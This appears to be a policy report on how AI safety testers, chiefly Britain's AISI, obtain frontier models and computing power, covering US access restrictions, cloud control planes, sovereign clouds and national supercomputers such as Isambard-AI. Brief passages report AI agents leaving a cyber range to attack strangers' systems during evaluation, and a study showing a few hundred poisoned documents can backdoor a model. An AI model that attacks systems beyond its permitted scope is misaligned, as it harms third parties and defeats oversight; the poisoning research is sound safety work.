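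The administration wants to go first mainly so that it has time to secure American systems. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Anthropic reported a preview of Mythos had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Until software makers fix such flaws, anyone with access to the model could be an attacker or a source of leaks. AISI's links with British signals intelligence may also make American officials more cautious about what they hand over. The official who spoke to Politico gave another reason, that the developers are American companies. This explains Washington's ability to insist on going first but doesn't justify it.

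The security argument supports a short delay better than it supports exclusion. Britain uses the same operating systems and browsers as the United States, and a second team of testers will probably find flaws that the first missed. American officials could share the model with AISI under strict conditions while repairs were under way.

The argument is even weaker for the June order, because the department cut off both allies and adversaries over a bypass that may have revealed nothing new. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also publicly used the order to justify his own department's break with Anthropic, which makes it harder to believe that security was the only motive.

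The order was not necessarily aimed at allies. The law professor Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that it may have reflected a real security concern or a disproportionate response, but that Europeans should not see it as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. The evidence from June mostly supports him, because the order applied equally to Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States and ended within three weeks. He wrote before the September request, which reportedly singled out an ally's testing institute by name. The motive makes little practical difference to that institute, because the model is unavailable either way.

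Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes and allies weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis. The allies mainly lose warning time. Suppose a model can break into a common type of hospital network. If AISI discovers this four weeks before release, British hospitals can use that time to prepare, which they couldn't do if AISI had to wait for the public launch. The United States also loses, since AISI might have found a jailbreak that American testers had overlooked.

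Restrictions also encourage countries to look for other suppliers. RUSI expects more of them to rely on open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, and notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter in June asking the government to drop the order, partly because Anthropic's models were only somewhat better than rivals such as the freely available Kimi K2.7. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls can't stop the spread of frontier AI at all.

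### If China stopped publishing weights

Countries that turn to Chinese models replace dependence on one foreign government with dependence on another. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that either of the two states that produce frontier models can withdraw access, and that open-weight models are a more politically exposed fallback than people commonly assume. Beijing could order its companies to stop publishing weights, for example if it came to see the models as military assets.

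A Chinese order restricting access to models would take effect more slowly than the American one. Washington cut off access to Fable 5 within hours because Anthropic or its cloud providers controlled every copy that customers used. China can't recall model files that a testing institute has already downloaded, so the institute would lose access only to future models.

If Chinese companies stopped publishing models today and no one else took their place, the existing models would become steadily less useful as a guide to the frontier. The gap of four to seven months that AISI found in hacking would grow by a month every month, reaching ten to 13 months after half a year.

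## Who controls a cloud data centre on a country's own soil?

An institute that has downloaded an open-weight model still needs computers to run it. Even if those computers are in a nearby data centre, a foreign company that operates the centre can cut off the institute's access from another continent.

### Site, owner, operator and chips

A cloud data centre's site, owner, operator and chip supplier can each belong to a different country. The host state can inspect or seize the building. The owner can sell or lease out the machines. The operator decides from day to day who may use them. The chip supplier has little hold over machines that already work, but the owner will need the supplier for spares and replacements.

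*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, similarly separates the amount of AI compute on a country's territory from the nationality of its owners. Even getting AI compute on home territory is hard, since only 33 countries have AI data centres, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

Two projects in the CNAS index show how different the answers can be.

| | Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | Adastra2 |
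|---|---|---|
| Site | Abu Dhabi | Montpellier, France |
| Owner | Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement | GENCI, a French public body |
| Operator | Oracle (American) | CINES, a French public computing centre |
| Chips | Over 4,000 from Nvidia (American) | 112 from AMD (American) |

Abu Dhabi's government has paid for a system with nearly 40 times as many chips as the French one, but an American company runs it.

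### The control plane

An operator runs a cloud data centre through its control plane, the software that grants access, schedules work, manages encryption keys and updates the machines. Suppose a tester in London rents 16 accelerators in a London data centre. The tester's software sends a signed request, and the identity service checks which account it came from and what that account may do. The scheduler then finds a server with free accelerators, reserves them and starts a virtual machine, which the tester can use as if it were a separate computer.

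The disks that hold the model's weights and the test questions are encrypted. To read them, the virtual machine requests a key from the key service, which checks the identity again before releasing the key. The model then runs on the rented accelerators while the control plane records the hours for billing. The operator also installs security fixes and new firmware, which sometimes requires restarting a machine.

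The software that controls a data centre in London can all run elsewhere. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, has an identity service that manages permissions, and for most of its data centres worldwide, changes to those permissions are processed in Northern Virginia. Data centres elsewhere keep copies of the permissions, so existing users can keep working if the connection to Northern Virginia fails.

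The operator can suspend a customer without entering the building. Once it marks the account as suspended, the identity service refuses the customer's requests, the scheduler stops its virtual machines and the key service withholds its encryption keys. The weights and results are still on disks in London, but the tester can't read them. If the British government seized the building, it would get the chips but not the keys. It might also struggle to start the servers, because some cloud servers run only software that their operator has signed.

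Parts of AWS's control plane in Virginia failed in October 2025. According to Amazon, a fault in the automatic system that maintains the internet addresses of one of its databases there spread to other services. For about 14 hours customers had trouble starting new virtual machines in that region, though machines already running kept working. The failure also disrupted services in Britain, including Lloyds Bank and the tax authority's website.

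An institute with its own cluster also needs a control plane, but can keep it in the same room. *Cascadia* (2026), a paper that proposes AI servers without a control plane, cites a Lenovo design with two head servers and three control servers for the scheduling software. Five ordinary servers are a modest requirement for a cluster that nobody outside the institute can suspend.

### How much do foreign companies run?

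In July 2026 Oxford researchers told British MPs that the UK hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of only about 0.1%. One of them, Amro Awad, said that foreign cloud providers overwhelmingly own and operate the rest. If those companies or their governments restricted access, he warned, "the physical servers in UK data centres could become unusable". Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) does not define sovereign control, so the 0.1% could change a good deal depending on the definition. The figure may also be less alarming for testing than it sounds. If the world's AI compute equals 15 million H100s, 0.1% is 15,000, almost 280 times the 54-chip testing cluster in the earlier example.

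The broadest evidence on other countries comes from *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers looked for data-centre projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool, used ordinary searches where it found nothing clear, and checked every entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with about $360 billion of investment, and recorded each operator's nationality where they could find it.

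| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run a modest number of projects, but these include many of the most expensive ones. They account for about 75% of investment in projects with a known operator. Because some operators are unidentified, the American share of all investment could be anywhere from 48%, if none of them is American, to 84%, if all of them are.

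Richardson and colleagues use investment as a stand-in for computing power, because few projects disclose their chips. This is reasonable for a rough estimate, but land and construction cost more in some countries than in others, and some of the planned projects will never open. Their data also ends in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building boom.

The review's definition of an operator is a less obvious problem, because it covers companies that run the building as well as those that provide cloud services. Its list of American operators includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space, power and connections for other companies' servers. Equinix could cut the electricity, but it doesn't normally hold its customers' passwords or encryption keys. The American share of control planes may therefore be lower than the American share of operators.

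The review also estimates that the American government could claim legal authority over about 76% of the world's compute. About 54% is in the United States, and American companies operate 48% of the other 46%, which adds 22 percentage points. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim is not the same as control, which depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements with the host country.

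More recent figures from a CNAS index, which covers 185 government-backed AI projects up to June 2026, show a similar pattern. More than three-fifths of the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. American companies therefore take part in about half of all the projects, though a partner's role may be limited to selling the chips. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% after the index was first published in April.

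Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* gives their shares for the last quarter of 2025 as 28%, 21% and 14%, or 63% together. Both use data from Synergy Research Group but may count different services, so the four-point difference isn't good evidence that the companies' combined share grew. Cloud spending also covers ordinary storage and websites, not just accelerators.

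Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been trying to make it easier to switch cloud providers. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) recommended formal investigations of Amazon and Microsoft under new powers over digital markets. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, the CMA's board decided not to prioritise these investigations and accepted voluntary changes instead. By October 2026 both companies had begun connecting their data centres to Google's and had stopped charging customers who switch provider to move their data out. The CMA said more was needed and kept the option of a full investigation under review.

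The CMA asked developers on 19 November for evidence about identity management and Kubernetes, a widely used open-source scheduler, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). Both are parts of the control plane, and a customer that has built everything around one provider's versions can't leave quickly. Easier switching would help an institute if Amazon suspended its account or had a long outage, but it would help much less against a US government order if the institute's alternative was Microsoft, which is also a US company.

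### How a foreign government reaches the operator

International law lets a state regulate both activity on its own territory and its own companies abroad. Two governments can therefore give a data centre's operator conflicting orders.

The government of a company's home country can order it to stop serving a customer. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic cut off foreign customers' access to models within hours, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that those customers had no contractual remedy. Ordering a cloud company to stop renting machines to an ally's government would use the same kind of leverage, but so far this is only a fear.

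Once the US Treasury puts a person or organisation on its sanctions list, American companies generally can't provide services to them without a licence, wherever the servers are. A cloud company that breaks this rule risks heavy penalties, so it has good reason to cut off a customer even when it is unsure the law requires it.

A government can demand data from a cloud provider without interrupting the service. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data they control in response to a valid warrant or other legal order, even if the data is stored abroad. The Act grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. It covers law enforcement demands, while other laws govern intelligence surveillance.

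In June 2025 the French Senate asked Microsoft France's legal director under oath whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. An account quoted by the House of Lords Library summarises his answer as "No". He also told the senators that no such transfer had ever happened. Amazon says that since it began reporting on this in 2020, it has not given the American government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States. These statements suggest that such demands are rare, but a testing institute with secret biology questions would be a more interesting target than most customers.

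If the institute holds its own encryption keys outside the provider's systems, the provider can hand over only encrypted files. This protects stored questions and results, but hiding them while the model runs would require a hardware-protected enclave.

### Suspensions on record

Cloud companies have cut off customers for several reasons, including an accident.

| Date | Provider and customer | What the customer lost | The provider's account |
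|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Amazon; Parler, a social network | All hosting, about a day after notice | Parler had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence |
| March 2024 | Microsoft; companies in Russia | Dozens of cloud products | EU sanctions prohibited the supply |
| May 2024 | Google; UniSuper, an Australian pension fund | A private cloud, with about a week of disruption | Staff left a setting blank, so the system deleted the cloud after a default one-year term |
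| Early 2025 | Microsoft; the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court | His email account | The sanctioned official was disconnected, but Microsoft never suspended services to the court |
| July 2025 | Microsoft; Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner | Email and other services for about a week | Microsoft had restored the services and was discussing continuity with the EU |
| September 2025 | Microsoft; a unit of Israel's defence ministry | Some storage and AI services | Microsoft does not allow mass surveillance of civilians |

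The case of the prosecutor, Karim Khan, is the closest to what European governments fear, because it followed American sanctions against an international body that most of them support. Microsoft's account does not make clear who took the final step, and the court kept its other Microsoft services. But later that year, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative.

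A provider that does business in many countries has to worry about the law in all of them, not only American law. The EU had just sanctioned Nayara, an Indian refiner part-owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, but India had not. An American company withdrew its services from Nayara because of the EU sanctions, then restored them after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

Microsoft applied its own rules when it withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. A provider can therefore withdraw a service from a government customer without an order from any government.

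No provider in these cases cut off the whole government of an American ally, or a testing institute. Turobov (2025), in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?*, warns that the United States could revoke Europe's access to American clouds by executive action, with no recourse for the governments affected. He notes that export controls, sanctions and the providers' own terms already allow access to be ended. These powers make a cut-off possible but are little evidence of how likely one is. American companies would lose some of their best customers in a general cut-off but almost nothing from a narrow order against one institute, so the narrow order is the more plausible danger for testing.

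### Testing on rented machines

AISI's open-source software suggests that it uses Amazon's cloud for at least some of its test environments. The institute has published an extension to Inspect, its testing framework, that runs test environments on EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines. Other extensions use Kubernetes or Proxmox, which an institute can install on its own servers. METR has also built its evaluation platform, Hawk, for Amazon's cloud. The published code shows that these testers can move some of their work, though it doesn't prove where a particular test ran.

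The providers' terms treat an attack on a cyber range differently from an attempt to jailbreak a model. Amazon lets customers attack their own rented machines without asking first, as long as the services involved are on its permitted list. It forbids attempts to overwhelm a service with traffic and requires approval for tests that use command-and-control servers, from which an attacker directs compromised computers. A realistic range may well need such servers. An agent that left the range and attacked a stranger's systems, as some did during AISI's evaluation with live internet access, would break any large provider's rules. The provider might suspend the account while it investigated.

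The rules on models are stricter. Amazon's responsible AI policy bans deliberate attempts to get round a model's safety filters, and Google's rules are similar, although Google may make exceptions for scientific work. Safeguard testing consists of such attempts, so an institute that reaches a model through a cloud company needs that company's written permission, because its agreement with the developer may not cover this testing. Without permission, the institute risks losing its account, and more effective testing increases that risk.

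Hosted model services can also expose hazardous results. Microsoft's standard service can keep flagged prompts and answers for human review, although approved customers can have this switched off. Biology tests would be flagged constantly. An institute can avoid this by running an open-weight model on rented virtual machines, but its transcripts would still be on the cloud provider's disks. That does not always deter governments, and British intelligence agencies reportedly agreed in 2021 to keep classified material in an Amazon system in Britain.

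Outages are a smaller problem. A 14-hour outage would take up about 8% of a week of pre-release testing, and attempts already under way might not be lost. But if an institute's range and the developer's model both run in Amazon's cloud, a single fault can stop both.

Large customers can also crowd out small ones. A request for accelerators fails if the region has none free, and providers can take back the machines they rent at the lowest prices, with two minutes' notice at Amazon. In January 2026 Microsoft reported that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future business. Providers have a strong reason to serve such a customer first, so an institute that expects to need chips in a particular week should reserve them in advance.

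### The case for renting

Renting is still much cheaper for an institute that tests only occasionally. If an H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and network, the 54-chip cluster would cost about $2.2 million. Renting enough time for the example's 1,000 long attempts costs about $35,000. The institute would have to run the full set of tests about 62 times before buying became cheaper, even if electricity, staff and repairs were free. Each set takes the cluster almost 11 days, so to break even within five years, the institute would have to keep it busy for more than a third of the time.

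The cloud also suits the uneven pace of testing. For roughly the same price, an institute can rent 540 chips for a day or so instead of 54 for 11 days, which could let it finish in time when a developer gives it only a week. When better chips come out, the institute can switch to renting those, while the provider keeps the old ones.

A government that builds its own data centre may wait years for it. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks in 12% of the projects they studied, with rates of 18% in Japan and 30% in Malaysia. A national data centre can also be physically attacked. Relying on foreign operators was safer for Ukraine, where RUSI credits cloud hosting with keeping government registries and battlefield systems available despite sustained cyber and physical attacks.

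For a testing institute, these advantages apply only to open-weight models and test environments, since renting accelerators gives it no access to closed weights.

### What a "sovereign cloud" changes

Providers have responded to these worries with "sovereign cloud" services, which promise the customer's country more control. According to CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum*, many countries that once asked for local storage and strong security now want full control of operations and sometimes majority local ownership.

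The offers differ mostly in who runs the control plane.

| Offer | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Separate identity and billing systems in the EU, run by EU residents | Amazon owns it |
| Microsoft's Azure Local | The machines stand in the customer's own building | Microsoft's online service normally manages them and bills by processor core |
| Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped version | No connection to the internet or to Google | The vendor still operates the racks and supplies the software |
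| S3NS and Bleu, in France | French companies operate the service | The software comes from Google and Microsoft |

Amazon says that its European service can keep running if it loses contact with the rest of the company, and that its European staff will have a copy of the source code. These measures protect against a broken cable or a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia, but they protect less well against an American court, which can order the American parent company to instruct its subsidiary. European law may forbid the subsidiary to comply, and the outcome then depends on which government the company fears more.

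Microsoft has promised to go to court to fight any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. But it would have to comply during the case unless the court quickly blocked the order, and an institute with a week to test a model can't wait for an appeal.

Critics call much of this "sovereignty washing", a charge France's digital minister made at a cloud summit in 2025. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares American clouds under European names with the Iraq Petroleum Company, which had little connection to Iraq beyond the location of the oil. The comparison is fair for services that promise only local storage, but less so for S3NS and Bleu. An American order could affect their customers only through the supply of software updates, not by simply closing an account.

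*Cascadia* notes that Google's isolated racks can run its closed Gemini models, which makes them the most interesting offer for testing. The British Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract for Google's isolated cloud in 2025. Google is therefore already willing to put closed weights in a customer's building, with no connection back to the company, if the customer is important enough. A testing institute would need more than the commercial product, including unreleased models and versions with the safeguards off. It would also want its own staff to run the racks so that Google's staff couldn't see the test questions.

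CSIS argues that countries don't need a sovereign cloud to have sovereign AI. This is at least partly right for testing, because an institute can keep its secret test questions on its own small cluster and rent machines for everything else. If the institute pays for a sovereign service, it can check the most important promise, that the service will keep working without the provider, before signing. To do this, it can disconnect the service from the provider for a month and try to start a new test.

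## What public computing capacity have countries built, and do safety testers get a share?

Many governments now pay for AI computing that their researchers and companies can use cheaply or for free. They buy it mainly to support science and economic growth, and safety testing is at most a small part of the plan. Britain has made the clearest public promise to give its testing institute a share, but has not said how large the share is.

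### Owning, contracting and calling up

A national compute reserve can take three forms. The state can own machines or fund a university to buy and run them. It can contract capacity from private operators. It can also keep the right to use capacity in an emergency, by moving other users off a public machine or taking priority on a private one.

A state-owned machine costs nearly as much idle as busy, but the state can choose who runs the control plane. Contracted capacity can be ready sooner, though the private operator controls access and the contract determines whether any chips will be free on a given day. A right to claim capacity in an emergency costs little until someone uses it. It helps only if officials have decided in advance whose work will stop and testers already have accounts and working software on the machine. Copying a 1.4-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection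 takes about 20 minutes, but clearing new users and setting up a secure test can take far longer.

Some governments already have broad emergency powers. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers requisition property, and the American Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. Neither government is known to have used these powers to get computing capacity for AI testing.

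A country could also negotiate a right to private capacity in advance. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) collects arguments for letting foreign companies build data centres in Europe in return for a guaranteed share of the capacity. In a crisis, that share could keep public services and defence systems running. A testing institute would have to compete with both for capacity. The think tank leaves open whether foreign companies and governments would agree to such a trade.

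### Isambard-AI

Britain's main public AI machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol. It is the largest part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of supercomputers that approved users can use for free. The government announced £225 million for Isambard-AI at the Bletchley Park AI summit in November 2023, when it also tripled the AIRR's budget to £300 million. According to Business News Wales' *Investment Boost Making British AI Supercomputing 30 Times More Powerful*, the government promised priority access for the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI.

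The machines were due to start running in summer 2024. A first phase of 168 chips was ready by then, but the full system opened only in July 2025. Even so, it took less than two years from funding to deployment, compared with the usual three to five for a supercomputer of this size, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. The builders saved time by putting the machine in what look like four large shipping containers instead of a conventional building.

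Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an H100 accelerator with an ordinary processor. The chips are grouped in fours into 1,362 nodes, each of which works as a single server. Each accelerator has 96 gigabytes of its own memory, so Kimi K3, at 4 bits per weight, would fit on four nodes, or 0.3% of the machine.

The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) designed and built Isambard-AI. *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* (University of Bristol, 2025) lists other suppliers, including the chip designer Arm, the storage company VAST and Contour, which designed the modular data centre. The government told Parliament in June 2026 that it chooses suppliers on value, security and performance, not nationality (UK Parliament, 2026).

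The University of Bristol operates the machine through its Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, which expected to have about 35 staff by summer 2026. The university's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* describes how the centre assembled and deployed the control software itself from open-source parts. No foreign cloud company can suspend a user's account, but the university still depends on American companies for spare chips and servers.

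### Who gets time on it

Users receive their allowance in GPU-hours, the same unit as the chip-hours in earlier examples. Isambard-AI would supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year if every chip ran nonstop. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, runs most of the application routes. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three, and UKRI has also offered an Innovator route with 2 million GPU-hours in total. University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* describes a separate route for start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund.

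| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours per project or company | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, industry and other organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| Innovator | AI projects, including early-stage products | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months |
| Open Access | Projects in the government's priority areas for science | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |
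| Sovereign AI | Companies in the fund's portfolio | Up to 1 million | Not published |
| AISI's own track | AISI | Not published | Not published |

In the Gateway route, an example of the ordinary process, applicants describe their project through an online portal and a member of the delivery team lightly reviews it. The reviewers sort applications into three tiers, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. Every two weeks they give out the available computing time, starting with the top tier and favouring people who have not used the AIRR before. If there isn't enough for everyone in a tier, they choose partly at random. Successful applicants can expect to start about a month after applying.

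A university group studying an open-weight model could accept these conditions. The 1,000 long attempts in the earlier example need 13,900 chip-hours, more than a Gateway award provides, but a project that has used over 90% of its hours can ask for another 50%. The process is far too slow for testing before a release, since a month's wait is longer than most testers get with the model. An institute also can't plan a test around a partly random selection process.

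Officials considered a more suitable arrangement early on. A presentation from STFC (2024), the research council for large scientific facilities, outlined the science department's proposed rules for the AIRR. The rules listed AI safety as one use and included reservations, which set chips aside for a user at a fixed time.

### What AISI has received

DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) guarantees AISI a dedicated track for computing capacity, to be used for work that includes evaluating models, red-teaming and analysing frontier risks. AISI decides how to divide this capacity among its projects, so it doesn't have to justify each one to UKRI. The Roadmap doesn't specify how many chips or hours AISI will get, or how quickly it can get more for an urgent test.

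A Sovereign AI company can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours, about 2% of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum. There is no comparable figure for the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gives a figure of more than £1.5 billion for its priority access, but this covers the whole AIRR and Britain's exascale supercomputing programme, which AISI shares with thousands of other people.

AISI has used the machine since the pilot phase for work ranging from everyday coding to large-scale training, according to the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026). One project was the data-poisoning study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, which the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* describes as the largest of its kind. The researchers found that a few hundred harmful documents were enough to poison a model, far fewer than many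 had assumed.

Another AISI project examined how stories about AI affect a model's behaviour. Emma Hindley, the official responsible for the AIRR, described the results on the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Node to Node* podcast in mid-2026. Models became less cooperative when trained on examples of hostile AI, such as the Terminator films, and more cooperative when trained on examples of helpful AI. AISI could not have done either study through an API, because both involved training models on altered data.

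AISI also shares some of its supercomputer time with outside researchers. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers from the safety group Geodesic Research write that their work would not have been possible without the access AISI gave them to Isambard-AI. They also used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate data and judge answers, so a project on a British supercomputer still relied partly on American APIs.

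All of these examples are research. AISI hasn't reported using Isambard-AI to test a closed model before release. It may well have tested open-weight models there, but it doesn't name the machine in its publications.

AISI and other British safety researchers also get cloud capacity from American companies. The Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI leads, offers grant holders up to £5 million of credits from Amazon Web Services, according to the UK government. In October 2026 Nvidia pledged to provide $50 million of computing a year for five years through British cloud companies. At $2.50 per H100-hour, that would keep about 2,300 chips running continuously, more than 40% of the number in Isambard-AI. But The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* names academic groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College as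 the main beneficiaries and does not mention a share for AISI.

### From 21 to 420 exaflops

The government plans to spend more than £1 billion to expand the AIRR from 21 AI exaflops in 2025 to 420 by 2030. An AI exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second in fast, low-precision arithmetic. Isambard-AI alone reaches a peak of 21 AI exaflops with 8-bit numbers, or about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip. The earlier testing example used 10¹⁴ per chip, about a fortieth of that peak.

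Matching twenty times Isambard-AI's capacity would take about 109,000 of its chips. The number should be lower, since the government will buy newer and faster ones. The government plans to combine dedicated supercomputers with cloud services, using the cloud for sudden peaks in demand and for running trained models. Private companies may design, build and operate some of the new systems. DSIT says the state will keep strategic control, but if a foreign company operated the machines, AISI could come to depend on that company's control plane.

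Most of the expansion had not arrived by late 2026. According to a minister's answer in Hansard, the AIRR had 5,448 Nvidia chips in Isambard-AI in April, unchanged since that machine's launch, and 1,024 Intel chips in Dawn, a smaller machine at Cambridge. The main addition since then is Zenith, a new machine at Cambridge. In January the government had set aside £36 million to increase the AIRR's capacity at Cambridge sixfold by spring, using AMD's MI355X chips, according to DSIT's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026).

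UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith in its Gateway route on 15 October. By November researchers had used Zenith for at least one published project, *Placing the Control Plane* (2026), which acknowledges time on both Zenith and Isambard-AI. Zenith also serves the National Compute Resource, a separate programme for general science, so the AIRR gets only part of its capacity.

At £36 million, the Cambridge expansion is unlikely to be as large as Isambard-AI, which is itself only 5% of the 2030 target. Hindley said in mid-2026 that a cloud system and another very large supercomputer were still to come. Much of the growth in the spending plan also comes late, and annual investment is not expected to pass £300 million until 2029. A £750 million national supercomputer is due in Edinburgh in 2027, but it will serve all of science, not only AI.

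### What other countries have built

Public investment in AI computing is growing quickly but very uneven. CNAS counted more government-backed infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. The top ten countries account for about 90% of the disclosed money, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These totals mix announced funding with money already spent, so the countries with the biggest plans may not have the most working chips.

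The table lists one leading machine or programme for each country, with its approximate size in 2025. "Not found" means there is no known public guarantee for the national testing body, though an unpublished one may exist.

| Country and programme | Size | Owner | Operator | Origin of the chips | Testers' guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: JUPITER, in Germany | 24,000 accelerators | EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | American (Nvidia) | Not found |
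| Canada: Killarney | 750 accelerators, mostly smaller models | Hosted by the University of Toronto | The university and the Vector Institute | American (Nvidia) | Not found |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | 38,000 accelerators | Private cloud companies | The same companies | American (mostly Nvidia) | Not found |
| Japan: ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 accelerators | AIST, a national research institute | AIST's subsidiary | American (Nvidia) | Not found |
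| South Korea: national GPU purchase | 13,000 accelerators | The state | Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao | American (Nvidia) | Not found |
| Australia: Setonix | 768 accelerators | Pawsey, a research partnership | Pawsey | American (AMD) | Not found |
| United States: Frontier | 37,900 accelerators | Department of Energy | A contractor, UT-Battelle | American (AMD) | Not found |

The numbers are a poor measure of speed because the chips differ so much. Frontier and Setonix use a chip from 2021, for example, while South Korea bought mostly Nvidia's much faster B200.

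India has gone furthest with contracted capacity. Companies offer their chips to the programme at agreed prices, approved users apply for time, and the government pays part of the bill. In 2025 the average price was about ₹65 an hour, less than a dollar. This lets the government build up a large pool without constructing a data centre, but the companies control the machines. In South Korea, the state pays for the chips, and private cloud companies install and run them. A testing institute in either country could use its national programme, but would need a written guarantee to be sure of getting chips in a particular week.

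The European Union had selected 19 "AI factories" by October 2025. These combine supercomputers with training and technical help, mainly for start-ups and researchers. According to CNAS, one of them, 1HealthAI in Spain, has a budget of $97 million and will give companies and research centres free support with AI for human, animal and environmental health. Such a centre could help a university test a medical model, but the EU's AI Office has no known right to a fixed number of computing hours there.

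Capacity is also scarce across Europe. The Future Society puts the EU's share of the world's AI supercomputing at about 5%, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. The EU plans to at least triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years, but its share could still fall if the rest of the world builds faster.

Canada has committed C$2 billion to a national AI compute strategy and C$50 million over five years to its AI safety institute. It could give the institute a sizeable cluster for a tiny part of the compute budget. In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot gives researchers computing time that federal agencies and companies contribute. The pilot resembles Britain's AIRR more closely than Frontier does, but the contributors own many of its machines.

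Testers without a guaranteed share may still have enough computing power. Japan's testing institute works with AIST, which owns ABCI 3.0, so it may be able to arrange time informally. But informal access is easiest to get when the machine has spare capacity, and a developer may release a model when it is fully booked.

### Testing without a national machine

Kenya has no national AI supercomputer, but it belongs to the international network of testing institutes and takes part in joint exercises. In one, published in June 2025, testers from nine members checked the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, with Kenya contributing Kiswahili.

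This kind of work needs people more than computing power. Speakers of each language have to translate the test questions, check that they still make sense and judge the answers. The larger version of Gemma 2 has 27 billion parameters, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on one H100. Mistral Large has 123 billion and needs four H100s. A country can rent those chips for a few days or use a partner's machine.

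Kenya's testers can therefore find faults that a better-equipped institute would miss. Running thousands of long cyber attempts would be much harder for them, and they would need a partner institute or a cloud account to do it.

South Africa is building a small shared cluster at the University of Cape Town. The project has a grant of about $4.2 million and aims to serve 300 users at five or more institutions by its third year, according to CNAS. The university has not disclosed how many accelerators it will buy. At the earlier price of $40,000 each, the whole grant would buy 105 H100s, but some of it has to pay for storage and other equipment.

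Fifty of those chips would be enough to load Kimi K3 and run long tests on it. The Future Society estimates that examining closed frontier models securely would take tens to low hundreds of GPUs. The Cape Town cluster is within that range, but the university intends it for research and has not announced a share for safety testing. A tester without a reservation couldn't expect many chips if all 300 users were active at once.

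### Short tests on a full machine

Public supercomputers are a poor fit for pre-release testing even when they are large enough. Testers need many chips for a few days, at a time the developer chooses, but universities and companies use these machines for projects that last months, and operators are under pressure to keep expensive chips busy.

Isambard-AI filled up within a year of opening. Its director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, said on a podcast in mid-2026 that it was "full all the time" and that applicants were asking for far more hours than the centre had. By then it had up to 4,000 users and about 1,000 projects, so giving AISI time on it leaves less for other users.

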